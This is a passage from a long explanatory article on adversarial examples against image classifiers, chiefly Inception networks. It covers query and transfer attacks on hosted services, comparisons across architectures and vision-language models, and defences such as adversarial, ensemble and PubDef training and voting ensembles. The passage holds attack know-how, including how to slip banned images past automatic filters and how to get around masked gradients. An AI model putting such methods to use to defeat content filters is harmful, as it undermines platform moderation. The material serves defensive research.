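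The 2024 paper *PuriDefense* describes another attack on Google's service, again with one image. The researchers used the Boundary Attack on a photograph of a dog, with a limit of 2,500 queries, and counted it as a success if "dog" was missing from the top five labels. They report an almost imperceptible difference from the original, but they judged this by eye and give no measured distance. In their own laboratory tests, however, the same attack with the same number of queries lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by less than 12 percentage points, so it failed on most images. The dog photograph may have been an unusually easy case, or the change may have been larger than the laboratory limit allowed.

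Only the SimBA test gives a success rate for query attacks on a large commercial photograph classifier, and because it used 50 images, its margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. The other two tests on Google Cloud Vision used one image each. All of the tests are at least two years old, and companies don't always announce when they replace their models, so a result from December 2017 may be for a classifier that no longer exists.

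### Do real attackers work this way?

Researchers ran all of the tests above. In 2022, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues objected that real attackers seldom compute gradients, and there are good reasons to expect this. Someone who just wants a wrong label has cheaper options, such as cropping the picture, covering part of it or trying another one. Inception-v3 mislabels about 22% of ImageNet's validation photographs with no attack at all. If errors were independent, a person who uploaded ten such photographs would have about a 92% chance of at least one wrong label. (Ten photographs of the same object would probably do less well, because the errors would be related.)

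The objection is weaker for random search. The Square attack computes no gradient, and SimBA's code is short enough that running it takes little knowledge of machine learning. The effort makes sense when a particular picture has to get past the classifier and still look right to people, for instance when someone wants to post a banned image despite an automatic filter. Cropping or covering that image might defeat its purpose.

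Researchers also disagree about how much the number of queries an attack needs deters attackers. Fenaux and colleagues expect rate limits to stop most query attacks. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who can submit millions of queries and switches to a new account or address after every ban. They cite measurements showing that online attackers commonly control many accounts, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't show that anyone uses those accounts to attack image classifiers.

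A lack of reported incidents wouldn't show that no attacks have happened, because a successful adversarial example looks like an ordinary mistake in a log that records only labels. An operator who keeps the uploaded images is more likely to notice a query attack, which often involves uploading hundreds or thousands of nearly identical images.

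## Are Inception networks easier to fool than other image classifiers?

An ordinarily trained Inception network is easy to fool, as is almost every undefended image classifier. It is harder to say whether Inception networks are more vulnerable than other classifiers, because the ranking of two networks can change with the perturbation budget, the attack and how each network was trained.

### What a fair comparison needs

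Both networks must be tested with the same perturbation budget, and one budget isn't enough. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer of about the same size and clean accuracy (76.9% and 76.8%). Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with a budget of 0.001 (about a quarter of one brightness step), DeiT-S labelled 22.1% of images correctly and ResNet-50 17.8%. At 4/255, or four steps, both scored zero. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, think that different budgets explain why earlier studies disagreed about transformers. They prefer to plot accuracy against the budget and compare the whole curves.

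Input size matters most when the L2 norm of the perturbation is limited. Inception-v3 takes 299×299 images and most other networks take 224×224, so an Inception input has 1.78 times as many values. An L2 limit of 5 allows a uniform change of about 3.3/255 on the smaller image but about 2.5/255 on the larger one, which makes the Inception network look more robust than it is.

The networks should also have similar accuracy on unaltered images, or the test should use only images that all of them label correctly. Without any attack, GoogLeNet mislabels about 30% of ImageNet's validation images and Inception-ResNet-v2 about 20%. If these mistakes count as successes, even an attack that changes nothing would have a success rate about ten percentage points higher on GoogLeNet.

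Training is harder to equalise. *RobustART* (2021) uses the same training settings for every architecture, but Liu and colleagues object that this produces weaker models than the best available. Similarly, when Bai and colleagues adversarially trained DeiT-S with a recipe designed for convolutional networks, its clean accuracy was 6.6 points lower and its accuracy under attack 8.4 points lower than with a recipe adapted to transformers.

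In a transfer test, the surrogate used to compute the perturbations shouldn't be closely related to only one of the networks being compared. Kurakin and colleagues report that Huang's contest attack fooled Inception-v3 on 96.74% of images, ResNet-50 on 92.78% and Inception-ResNet-v2 on 92.32%. These figures can't be used to rank the networks, even though Inception-v3 was fooled most often, because Huang had used all three to compute the perturbations.

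### Eighteen networks in one test

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*. Five were Inception networks: GoogLeNet, Inception-v2, v3 and v4, and Inception-ResNet-v2. The others were AlexNet, two VGG networks, three ResNets, three DenseNets, three small MobileNets and NASNet, whose design came from an automated search.

The researchers drew 1,000 random validation images and left out, for each network, those it already got wrong. Iterative attacks succeeded on nearly all the rest, so success rates couldn't separate the networks. Su and colleagues instead searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce a randomly chosen label, and used its average size as the measure of robustness. For the L∞ norm, they found that this size falls as accuracy rises:

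$$\text{average } L_\infty \text{ size}=0.029\,\ln(1-a)+0.062$$

Here $a$ is top-1 accuracy, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Halving a network's error rate lowers the average by 0.02, or about 5/255. The formula gives about 9.6/255 for AlexNet, 6.5/255 for VGG-16, 3.8/255 for Inception-ResNet-v2 and 2.8/255 for NASNet, the most accurate of the 18.

This is weaker evidence for a trade-off than it looks. Su and colleagues fitted the line to only six networks: AlexNet, the two VGG networks, the deepest ResNet, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet. They chose these because no other network in the test beat them on both accuracy and robustness. Selecting networks this way guarantees a downward slope, because any network that was both more accurate and more robust than another would have excluded it. One of the networks left out, a MobileNet with only 59.1% accuracy, was among the easiest in the test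 to fool.

Within families, though, more accurate networks seem harder to fool. Deeper Inception networks, ResNets and DenseNets are more accurate than shallower ones and needed slightly larger L∞ perturbations. If GoogLeNet, the shallowest Inception network, needed no larger a perturbation than Inception-ResNet-v2, the deepest, then roughly 3.8/255 was enough to fool it on average. VGG-16, which is less than two points more accurate than GoogLeNet, needed 6.5/255. By this measure, Inception networks are easier to fool than VGG networks when the attacker has the weights. But the GoogLeNet estimate relies on a fitted curve, and other attacks don't show the same gap. The universal perturbations described earlier worked about equally well on GoogLeNet and VGG-19.

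The L2 results are harder to use because Su and colleagues may have overcorrected for input size. They divided L2 distortion by the number of pixels. If they divided the norm itself rather than its square, they overcorrected, because the norm grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. A network with a 299×299 input would then look about 25% less robust than one with a 224×224 input that needed the same change per pixel.

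### Transfer within and between families

Su and colleagues also tested all 306 ordered pairs of different networks, using one network's adversarial examples to attack the other. Perturbations made on the VGG networks transferred well to all the others, while most perturbations made on other networks transferred well only within the same family of networks. Transfer sometimes worked better in one direction. For example, perturbations made on VGG-16 often fooled Inception-v2, but the reverse was much less common.

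With an iterative attack, transfer was close to 100% between networks within the ResNet, DenseNet and VGG families. Su and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use this to identify a hidden architecture by sending examples made for each family and seeing which ones work. However, their experiment allowed perturbations of up to 0.3, or about 77/255, nearly five times the largest allowed in the 2017 contest.

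At 16/255, an attacker gains much less from crafting examples on a network in the same family as the target. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues trained two copies of Inception-v3 from different random starting weights. Of the examples made with the basic iterative method that fooled one copy, 41% to 46% also fooled the other, and 30% to 33% fooled Inception-v4. An operator who trains an Inception network from scratch therefore gets some protection because its weights differ from the public ones, even though the architecture is identical.

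### Making Inception-v3 wider or deeper

The same paper contains the most controlled study of how network size affects robustness. Kurakin and colleagues multiplied the number of filters in every convolution of Inception-v3 by a factor between 0.5 and 2. A layer's weight count depends on both its inputs and its outputs, so the narrowest network had roughly a quarter of the usual weights and the widest about four times as many. The researchers trained each size with and without adversarial training and measured robustness as accuracy on adversarial images divided by accuracy on clean images.

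Without adversarial training, a network of intermediate width was the most robust. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that a network gains robustness with size until it is large enough to overfit in some respect. With adversarial training, robustness increased with width throughout the range, with some exceptions for iterative attacks. At double width, the ratio for one-step attacks approached 1, meaning that the attack hardly lowered accuracy. No network's ratio came close to 1 for iterative attacks.

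Depth made little difference by itself. When Kurakin and colleagues added two Inception blocks to an Inception-v3 trained without adversarial examples, its accuracy against the one-step least-likely-class method at 16/255 rose only from 29.5% to 31.6%. A larger network may, however, make better use of adversarial training.

### Do Inception's design features matter?

Residual connections have received the most attention. In a block with a residual connection, the gradient can return to the image along two routes, either through the layers that compute the correction or along the shortcut around them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, found that the gradient along the shortcut transfers better. Their attack reduces the contribution of the other route by a factor $\gamma$:

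$$\nabla_x \ell=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_L}\prod_{i=0}^{L-1}\Big(1+\gamma\,\frac{\partial f_{i+1}}{\partial z_i}\Big)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $z_i$ is the output of block $i$, $z_0$ is the image and $f_{i+1}$ is the correction that the next block adds. With $\gamma=1$ this is the ordinary gradient. Wu and colleagues used 0.2 for ResNets and 0.5 for DenseNets, which have many more shortcuts. The table gives the success rate on 5,000 images at 16/255.

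| Surrogate and gradient | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ordinary | 45.0% | 26.6% | 21.0% | 19.1% |
| ResNet-152, mostly shortcuts | 79.9% | 57.2% | 48.6% | 45.4% |
| DenseNet-201, ordinary | 57.6% | 36.0% | 31.8% | 25.9% |
| DenseNet-201, mostly shortcuts | 82.7% | 65.5% | 58.8% | 55.0% |

Shortcuts made ResNets and DenseNets better surrogates for computing perturbations, but residual connections don't seem to make an Inception network easier to attack by transfer. Inception-ResNet-v2, the only one of the four attacked networks with shortcuts, was the hardest to fool in every row. The best comparison for it is Inception-v4, which has almost the same clean accuracy, though Inception-ResNet-v2 is also deeper and has more weights. Wu and colleagues didn't use Inception-ResNet-v2 as a surrogate.

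In the table, VGG-19 also looks much easier to fool than any Inception network, the reverse of the white-box estimate. Input size may explain part of this gap. Wu and colleagues enlarged the images before giving them to the Inception networks, and Su and colleagues found that simple resizing can greatly reduce transfer. But input size probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, every network received 224×224 images and the momentum attack still fooled VGG-16 more often (57.9% of images) than Inception-v3 (37.4%).

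Published studies don't seem to isolate the other features. To test the parallel branches, researchers would have to train two networks that differ only in whether they have them. The finished network doesn't include the auxiliary classifiers, so they could affect an attack only through the weights they helped to train. There is a little evidence on label smoothing. Kurakin and colleagues found that removing label smoothing, dropout (another regulariser) or both from adversarially trained versions of Inception-v3 raised accuracy on adversarial images by 1 to 1.5 points and slightly lowered it on clean ones.

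The larger input probably matters little under an L∞ budget. Enlarging a photograph gives the attacker more values to change, but it also spreads the same visual evidence over more values, so each should count for less. However, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that AutoAttack, unlike other attacks, becomes less effective as image resolution rises, so a network with a larger input might look more robust than it is in an AutoAttack test.

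### Would a vision transformer be safer?

Bai and colleagues' result at 4/255 means that replacing a convolutional network with an ordinarily trained transformer doesn't remove the problem. They also tested attacks using four textured patches that covered at most 10% of the picture. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%, but DeiT-S had trained on heavily altered images, some with a rectangle from another photograph pasted in. When ResNet-50 trained with two of the same kinds of alteration, it kept 52.4%.

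Adversarial training gave a similar result. At 4/255, DeiT-S scored 35.5% against AutoAttack and ResNet-50 scored 26.4%. Bai and colleagues then replaced ResNet-50's activation function (the non-linear step after each layer) with the smoother one that transformers use, and the gap disappeared. They didn't test an Inception network, but Inception networks use the same kind of activation function as the original ResNet-50, so the same change might remove part of any disadvantage they have against a transformer.

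Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion from a larger set of 55 models. They found that adversarial training works much better on transformers than on convolutional networks, and that their best architecture, the Swin transformer, kept more than 60% accuracy at 4/255. Both results may be right, because Bai and colleagues compared two closely matched small networks, while Liu and colleagues included much larger ones and tuned their training. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) still describes the literature as conflicting. Researchers also still use strong convolutional networks, which make up two of the four high-performing robust classifiers chosen for *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). The other two are transformers.

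The evidence is too thin to rank Inception networks against other classifiers by how easily they are fooled. Liu and colleagues tested no Inception networks, and Su and colleagues tested no transformers. Wang and colleagues tested Inception networks and transformers, but they made most of their perturbations on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, so the comparison probably favours the transformers. Transformers are still vulnerable to transfer attacks. One such attack, GRA, fooled the Swin transformer on 70.9% of images and Inception-v3 on 81.9%.

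The best reason to replace an Inception network is that newer architectures remain more accurate after adversarial training. Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, is 78.1% accurate on unperturbed images, about the same as an ordinary Inception-v3. An operator could therefore switch to it without losing accuracy on normal uploads, but it has about eight times as many weights, so each prediction would probably take more computation.

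### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about a picture in words, so a service could use one to label images. The model processes the picture with a neural network called the vision encoder, and an attacker who has the weights can compute gradients through it. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes an untargeted projected gradient descent attack on two open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. The attack made both models' answers less accurate. Llama 3.2 Vision's accuracy fell less, particularly under larger perturbations, but it was also lower before the attack. The models differ in both architecture and training, so the comparison can't show which of these differences explains the smaller drop.

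*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the robustness of the strongest vision encoders it tested to adversarial training, first on image-text pairs from the web and then on ImageNet. The tests used a perturbation budget of 1/255, a quarter of the smallest budget in the 2017 contest, so they don't show how well these encoders would resist the larger perturbations used in most studies of Inception networks.

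## Can the classifier itself be made harder to fool?

Adversarial training mixes adversarial examples, with their correct labels, into the images a network learns from. It changes only the network's weights, so predictions need no extra computation when a service runs the trained network. The first large attempt, on Inception-v3, removed nearly all the effect of one weak attack but did almost nothing against stronger ones. Later versions of the defence are largely attempts to resist those stronger attacks.

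### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as the same search with an attack inside it:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the loss after the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the budget. The outer minimization finds the weights that make the average of this worst loss as small as possible. If the worst loss for an image is close to zero, no perturbation within the budget can change its label.

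Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network as large as Inception-v3, so developers run an attack and use whatever loss it reaches. A weak attack may stop far short of the maximum, and training then lowers the loss on that attack's images instead of the worst-case loss. A stronger attack gets closer but takes more computation, and developers have to run it again for each image every time the image comes up in training.

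### Inception-v3 trained on one-step examples

Kurakin and colleagues chose a cheap attack, the one-step least-likely-class method, which needs one extra gradient per perturbed image. Each training step on each machine went as follows:

1. Read a batch of 32 training images.
2. Compute perturbations for 16 of them, using the network's current weights.
3. Replace those 16 images with their perturbed versions.
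4. Update the weights once, using the whole batch.

They found it important to include both clean and adversarial images in every batch. Batch normalisation depends on the contents of the current batch, so a network trained on the two kinds in separate batches would presumably learn from statistics that fit neither.

A weighted loss controls how much the adversarial images count:

$$\text{Loss}=\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}}L(x_i,y_i)+\lambda\sum_{\text{adversarial}}L(x_i^{adv},y_i)\Big)$$

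Here $m=32$ is the batch size, $k=16$ is the number of adversarial images and $\lambda=0.3$ is the weight of each one. The adversarial images were half of the batch but carried only 23% of the total weight.

Kurakin and colleagues also drew a new perturbation budget for each image, because a fixed budget made the network robust only to perturbations of that size. The budgets ranged from 0 to 16/255, with small ones more likely than large ones. They trained on 50 machines, so each update covered 1,600 images, and stopped after about 150,000 updates, or 187 passes through ImageNet's training set.

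The table shows how often the network gave the right label. The iterative results come from a slightly earlier point in training, when clean accuracy was 77.4%.

| Attack at 16/255 | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One-step least-likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Basic iterative | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points and removed most of the one-step attack's effect. The iterative attacks worked about as well as before, and the basic iterative method was slightly more effective against the adversarially trained network than against the ordinary one. Results were similar with a smaller perturbation budget. At 2/255, accuracy under the iterative least-likely-class attack was 29.1% for the adversarially trained network and 23.3% for the ordinary one.

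In a separate comparison, including just 4 adversarial images in each training batch of 32 raised accuracy against one-step attacks at 16/255 from 29.7% to 65.8%, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. With 16 adversarial images, it reached 75.4%. Filling the whole batch with them added another 0.4 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. Training on random noise instead of computed perturbations didn't help.

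### When the perturbation gives away the label

Kurakin and colleagues also trained and tested a network with the fast gradient sign method. It correctly labelled 76.6% of clean images and 87.0% of adversarial ones at a perturbation size of 16/255, so the attack appeared to improve its accuracy.

They call the cause label leaking. The fast gradient sign method uses the true label to compute the pattern it adds to an image. One-step patterns like this are simple and predictable, so a network trained on millions of them can learn to infer the label from the pattern. A real attacker has no reason to use a pattern that reveals the true label, so accuracy measured this way is weak evidence of security.

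The effect disappeared with attacks that don't use the true label, such as the one-step least-likely-class method. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because their patterns are more varied. For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label in the formula with the network's most likely label. Higher accuracy on adversarial images than on clean ones is a reason to suspect the test, but lower accuracy doesn't rule out leaking. In the handwritten-digit classifier from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 79 of 10,000 labels had leaked at one budget, and nobody had noticed because the attack's errors far outnumbered them.

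### Gradients that mislead the attack

The 73.9% in the table is also less impressive than it looks, even though the least-likely-class method doesn't leak labels. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that a network can achieve a low loss on one-step examples in two ways. It can become robust, or its loss can become so sharply curved around each image that the gradient there gives the attack a poor direction. In the second case, the one-step attack produces a weak perturbation even though a much more damaging one exists within the budget. Training doesn't favor the first outcome over the second, because it measures only the loss on one-step examples.

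Their measurements suggest that the adversarially trained Inception-v3 had largely taken the second route. On an ordinary Inception-v3, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with 7% on the trained network. The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 compared with 0.10), but they had become a poor guide to the loss a little further from the input, a problem known as gradient masking.

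An attacker can get around this by moving away from the original image before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues used half the budget to move each pixel value randomly up or down, then the other half for a one-step gradient attack from there. At a total budget of 16/256 (about 16/255), this raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random step reached 58.3%, so a random first step from the original image was more useful than a gradient step.

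Perturbations computed on other networks avoid the masked gradients. One-step perturbations from Inception-v4 gave the trained network an error rate of 36.3%, ten points higher than perturbations computed on the trained network itself. An ordinary network makes more errors on perturbations computed on itself than on those from another network. These results showed that even a simple one-step attack could fool the trained network when transferred from another. Kurakin and his co-authors had hoped that the trained network would be safe from transfer attacks, since the iterative attacks that still beat it transfer poorly.

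The defence barely hinders a patient attacker who has the model's weights. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) tested several white-box attacks on an ordinary Inception-v3 and on a public version trained on one-step least-likely-class adversarial examples. The tests used the 1,000 development images from the 2017 contest, excluding those the network already misclassified. The table gives the success rate, with the average L2 size of the successful perturbations in brackets.

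| Attack | Ordinary Inception-v3 | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 97% (5.92) | 6% (6.40) |
| Iterative gradient sign | 100% (5.54) | 97% (29.94) |
| Projected gradient descent, L2 | 100% (1.80) | 100% (3.89) |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 99% (4.91) | 95% (6.43) |

Iterative gradient sign still succeeded on nearly every image, but it needed a change equivalent to moving every pixel value by about 15/255, which would often be visible. Projected gradient descent needed the equivalent of about 1.9/255, which was roughly double what it needed before adversarial training but still far too small to see.

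The last row probably makes the attack look weaker than it is. Carlini and Wagner's own L2 perturbations on an ordinary Inception-v3 averaged 0.32 for the easiest of 100 target labels, about a fifteenth of the 4.91 here, so Zhang and colleagues may have run the search for much less time.

### Perturbations from other networks

Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues proposed as a remedy, takes some of the training perturbations from other networks whose weights never change. The network in training can't make those perturbations weaker by distorting its own gradients. (The finished service runs one network, despite the name.)

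Half of each batch consisted of one-step least-likely-class examples, computed either on the network in training or on one of two or three fixed networks. For Inception-v3, the first version used an ordinary Inception-v3 and a ResNet as the fixed networks, and the second added Inception-ResNet-v2. Training took about 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for the earlier method, because these examples were harder and the batches were smaller.

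The researchers tested with Inception-v4 and two ResNets, none of which had been used in training. They ran five attacks on each network and on all three together, and recorded the highest error rate among the 20 results. The budget was again 16/256.

| Network and training | No attack | One-step white-box attack | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
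| Inception-v3, adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception-v3, ensemble adversarial (two fixed networks) | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception-v3, ensemble adversarial (three fixed networks) | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

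Inception-ResNet-v2 improved most against transferred attacks, the worst of which raised its error rate less than seven percentage points above the clean rate. Adding a third fixed network barely helped Inception-v3 against transferred attacks. It also made Inception-v3 much weaker against the one-step white-box attack, because fewer of the model's training examples came from its own gradients. The main benefit seems to come from training on perturbations that the network can't influence, and varying their sources seems to add little.

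The ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2 was a baseline in the 2017 contest and won the first development round with 95.3% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for the runner-up. Tramèr and colleagues then published its weights, and most of the top defences in the final round built on it. The entry with the best worst-case result randomly changed the image before passing it to this network.

Ensemble adversarial training did not solve white-box attacks, since iterative attacks and the attack with a random first step caused about as many errors as before. Its protection against transfer attacks also depended on the attacks available at the time. Tramèr and colleagues proved a bound on the error from a future transfer attack, but only if that attack isn't much stronger on average than those used in training. Within two years, Dong and colleagues developed a stronger attack that used smoothed perturbations.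 They broke eight defences with it, including three adversarially trained Inception networks.

### Training on multi-step attacks

A more direct way to close the loophole is to approximate the inner maximum more closely. If the training attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each, a network gains much less by distorting its gradient at the starting point. Adding a random first step to a one-step attack doesn't achieve the same thing. Tramèr and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier that way, and it correctly labelled over 90% of examples from that attack but only 18.0% of those from a 20-step attack.

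Kurakin and colleagues tried training Inception-v3 on iterative adversarial examples. The network didn't become robust, and it lost significant accuracy on clean images. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. They allowed perturbations of up to 16/255, whereas later ImageNet researchers mostly train and test at 4/255, so the later successes are on an easier task.

The amount of computation was another obstacle. An ordinary update takes one forward and backward pass through the network per image. A ten-step attack adds ten more, so training takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. Using the one-step method on half of each batch takes only about 1.5 times as much as ordinary training.

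RobustBench is a public benchmark that collects defended networks and tests them with AutoAttack. For ImageNet it uses a budget of 4/255 and 5,000 validation images. Each network is measured on clean accuracy and on robust accuracy, the share of images it still labels correctly under attack. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020, for years a common reference point, has a clean accuracy of about 63% and a robust accuracy of roughly 36%. Newer networks do much better on both measures. On RobustBench, Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L has a clean accuracy of 78.0%, and their Swin transformer has a robust accuracy of 59.6%, slightly less than in their own tests. Defended networks now lose only a modest amount of clean accuracy, on average about four points among the ImageNet networks that Fenaux and colleagues attacked.

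Little of this progress has involved Inception networks. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) used six adversarially trained ImageNet networks from RobustBench: two ResNets, a ConvNeXt and three transformers. Its Inception-v3 came from a library of ordinary networks. An operator who wants a ready-made network whose robust accuracy has been tested will therefore probably have to choose one outside the Inception family.

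### Training against public surrogates

A hosted service that keeps its weights secret doesn't strictly need white-box robustness. Sitawarin and colleagues designed PubDef to defend against an attacker who downloads public networks, computes perturbations on them and sends the results to the service. They assumed the attacker can't train a surrogate or refine an image through many queries, so the service has to stop query attacks by other means.

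PubDef resembles ensemble adversarial training, but every training perturbation comes from a public network:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\sum_i \pi_i\,L\big(f_\theta(x_i^{adv}),y\big)\Big]$$

Each $x_i^{adv}$ comes from one combination of a public network and an attack, and $\pi_i$ is that combination's weight. Since the perturbations don't depend on $\theta$, the developer can compute them all before training starts.

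The choice of public networks matters more than their number. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted the networks by how they were trained: normally, on adversarial examples, or for robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur. For ImageNet, they used one network of each kind and a single attack, projected gradient descent. For CIFAR-10, they also had a fourth kind, trained on L2 perturbations. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the corruption-trained network reduced accuracy under attack by 31.7 points, while training on all 24 public networks raised it by only about one point.

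Including defended networks among the sources corrects a weakness in the 2017 method, which used only undefended fixed networks. Fenaux and colleagues estimate that testing with only undefended surrogates can understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73.

After training, the networks were tested against 264 transfer attacks, generated by applying 11 methods to each of 24 public networks, including Inception-v3. The table gives each network's accuracy under the attack that worked best against it.

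| Training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4% | 0.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Multi-step adversarial | 63.0% | 36.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% | 96.1% | 88.6% |

PubDef lost less than two points of accuracy on clean ImageNet images, and it also resisted attacks it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy was 70.6% against the kinds of attack used in training and 63.0% against the most damaging of the others.

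PubDef's 27-point lead over multi-step training on ImageNet is probably overstated. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the comparison comes from a 2020 paper, and a ResNet-50 from that paper is also on the list of 24 public networks. If they are the same network, the "transfer" attack on it was a white-box attack. That would be a fair test for an operator who runs a public robust network unchanged, but not for one who trains a private network. The 17 defended networks that Fenaux and colleagues attacked using defended surrogates lost only about four points on average. On CIFAR-10, where the adversarially trained network isn't on the public list, PubDef's lead was 20 points.

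PubDef also takes about half as much computation to train as multi-step training, by Sitawarin and colleagues' estimate for 50 passes through the data with four public networks. Most of that computation goes to generating four perturbed versions of every image for each public network, which is done only once. Using one version instead of four lowered ImageNet accuracy under attack by only 0.2 points, so an operator could avoid much of this work too.

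PubDef gives little or no protection outside the situation it was built for. A white-box attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, the Square attack with 1,000 queries reduced it to 8.8%, while a network with multi-step adversarial training kept 67.3%. When the researchers added random noise to each incoming image, the two models were about equally accurate, at 79.8% and 78.9%. PubDef therefore needs to be combined with a working defence against query-based attacks.

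A determined attacker could also label a set of images, or have the service label them, and train a private surrogate, but perturbations made on it might not transfer. Tramèr and colleagues found that perturbations made on one of their ensemble-trained Inception-v3 networks didn't fool the other, although both had gone through nearly the same training. Newer attacks may be a greater danger. The 11 methods in the test don't include OPS, which fooled an undefended Inception-v3 almost every time, and Sitawarin and colleagues considered only L∞ perturbations, so the test doesn't cover patches either. Their ImageNet model was a ResNet-50, and the method's effect on an Inception network hasn't been measured.

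### Averaging and voting

Instead of retraining, an operator could run several networks on every upload and average their scores or take a vote. This looks promising against an attack aimed at only one of the networks. *Clipping Free Attacks Against Artificial Neural Networks* (Addad, Kodjabachian and Meyer, 2018) tested five Inception-family networks on the contest's development images. They were ordinary and adversarially trained versions of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, plus an ordinary Inception-v4. A white-box attack on the adversarially trained Inception-v3 at 4/255 produced the chosen label on 97.6% of images. The same images never produced that label on the other four networks, which would have outvoted the attacked network every time.

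An attacker with all five sets of weights can compute gradients through the group as if it were one larger network, by adding up the five losses and following the gradient of the sum. Against this attack, the vote gave the attacker's chosen label on 83.0% of images at 4/255 and 99.8% at 16/255.

At a perturbation size of 4/255, the majority vote was easier to fool than three of its five models. The attack succeeded on 95.6% and 92.5% of images for the two versions of Inception-v3, 59.2% for Inception-v4, and about 31% for each version of Inception-ResNet-v2. The attack usually fooled both Inception-v3 models, so it needed only one more model for a majority.

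The linear score used earlier shows how much averaging can help at best. Suppose five networks each have 268,203 weights of the same size, with unrelated signs. Averaging the networks makes some of these weights cancel, leaving weights that are on average 37.5% as large as a single network's. The attacker then needs about 2.7 times the budget to shift the score by the same amount, while the operator runs five times the computation. Real networks trained on the same photographs have partly similar gradients, so the gain should be smaller.

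An attacker who doesn't have the weights of a hosted ensemble has to rely on perturbations transferring from other networks. The zero transfer in the first experiment is a poor guide to how often this would work, because those perturbations aimed at a particular label on one network and used none of the techniques that improve transfer. When Addad and colleagues attacked four of the five networks together, more than 30% of the attacks carried over to the fifth. Attackers who compute perturbations on several public networks at once are therefore already using a method suited to attacking an ensemble.

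Researchers have also trained ensembles to give their members different weaknesses. Sitawarin and colleagues tested two such methods, DVERGE and TRS, each combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, under the best transfer attack, the ensembles kept 59.6% and 66.7% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, TRS kept 39.1% and the single network 32.8%, but TRS's clean accuracy was about five points lower. Both methods required too much compute for the researchers to train them on ImageNet.

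Choosing a network at random for each upload doesn't make the idea work either. In one of their experiments, Sitawarin and colleagues trained four networks, each to resist perturbations from a different public network. With the best probabilities for choosing among the four, the service could expect 73.0% accuracy against an attacker who also chose well. A single network trained on perturbations from all four public networks was at least 90.4% accurate against perturbations from each one.

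## Can the server clean or randomise the image before classifying it?

An operator who doesn't want to retrain a classifier $f$ can add a processing step $m$ that alters each uploaded image $x$, so that $f$ labels $m(x)$ instead. The classifier's weights stay the same, so the step works with a public Inception-v3 or a private network. The operator can replace the step at any time or combine it with adversarial training.

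Cleaning or randomising the image is meant to disrupt the perturbation, which depends on exact pixel values, while keeping what people recognise in the picture. In the tests described earlier, JPEG compression, blur and noise undid many iterative attacks. But the attackers hadn't prepared for these steps, and most of the disagreement about such defences is over what happens when an attacker has.

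### Compression, coarser colours and smoothing

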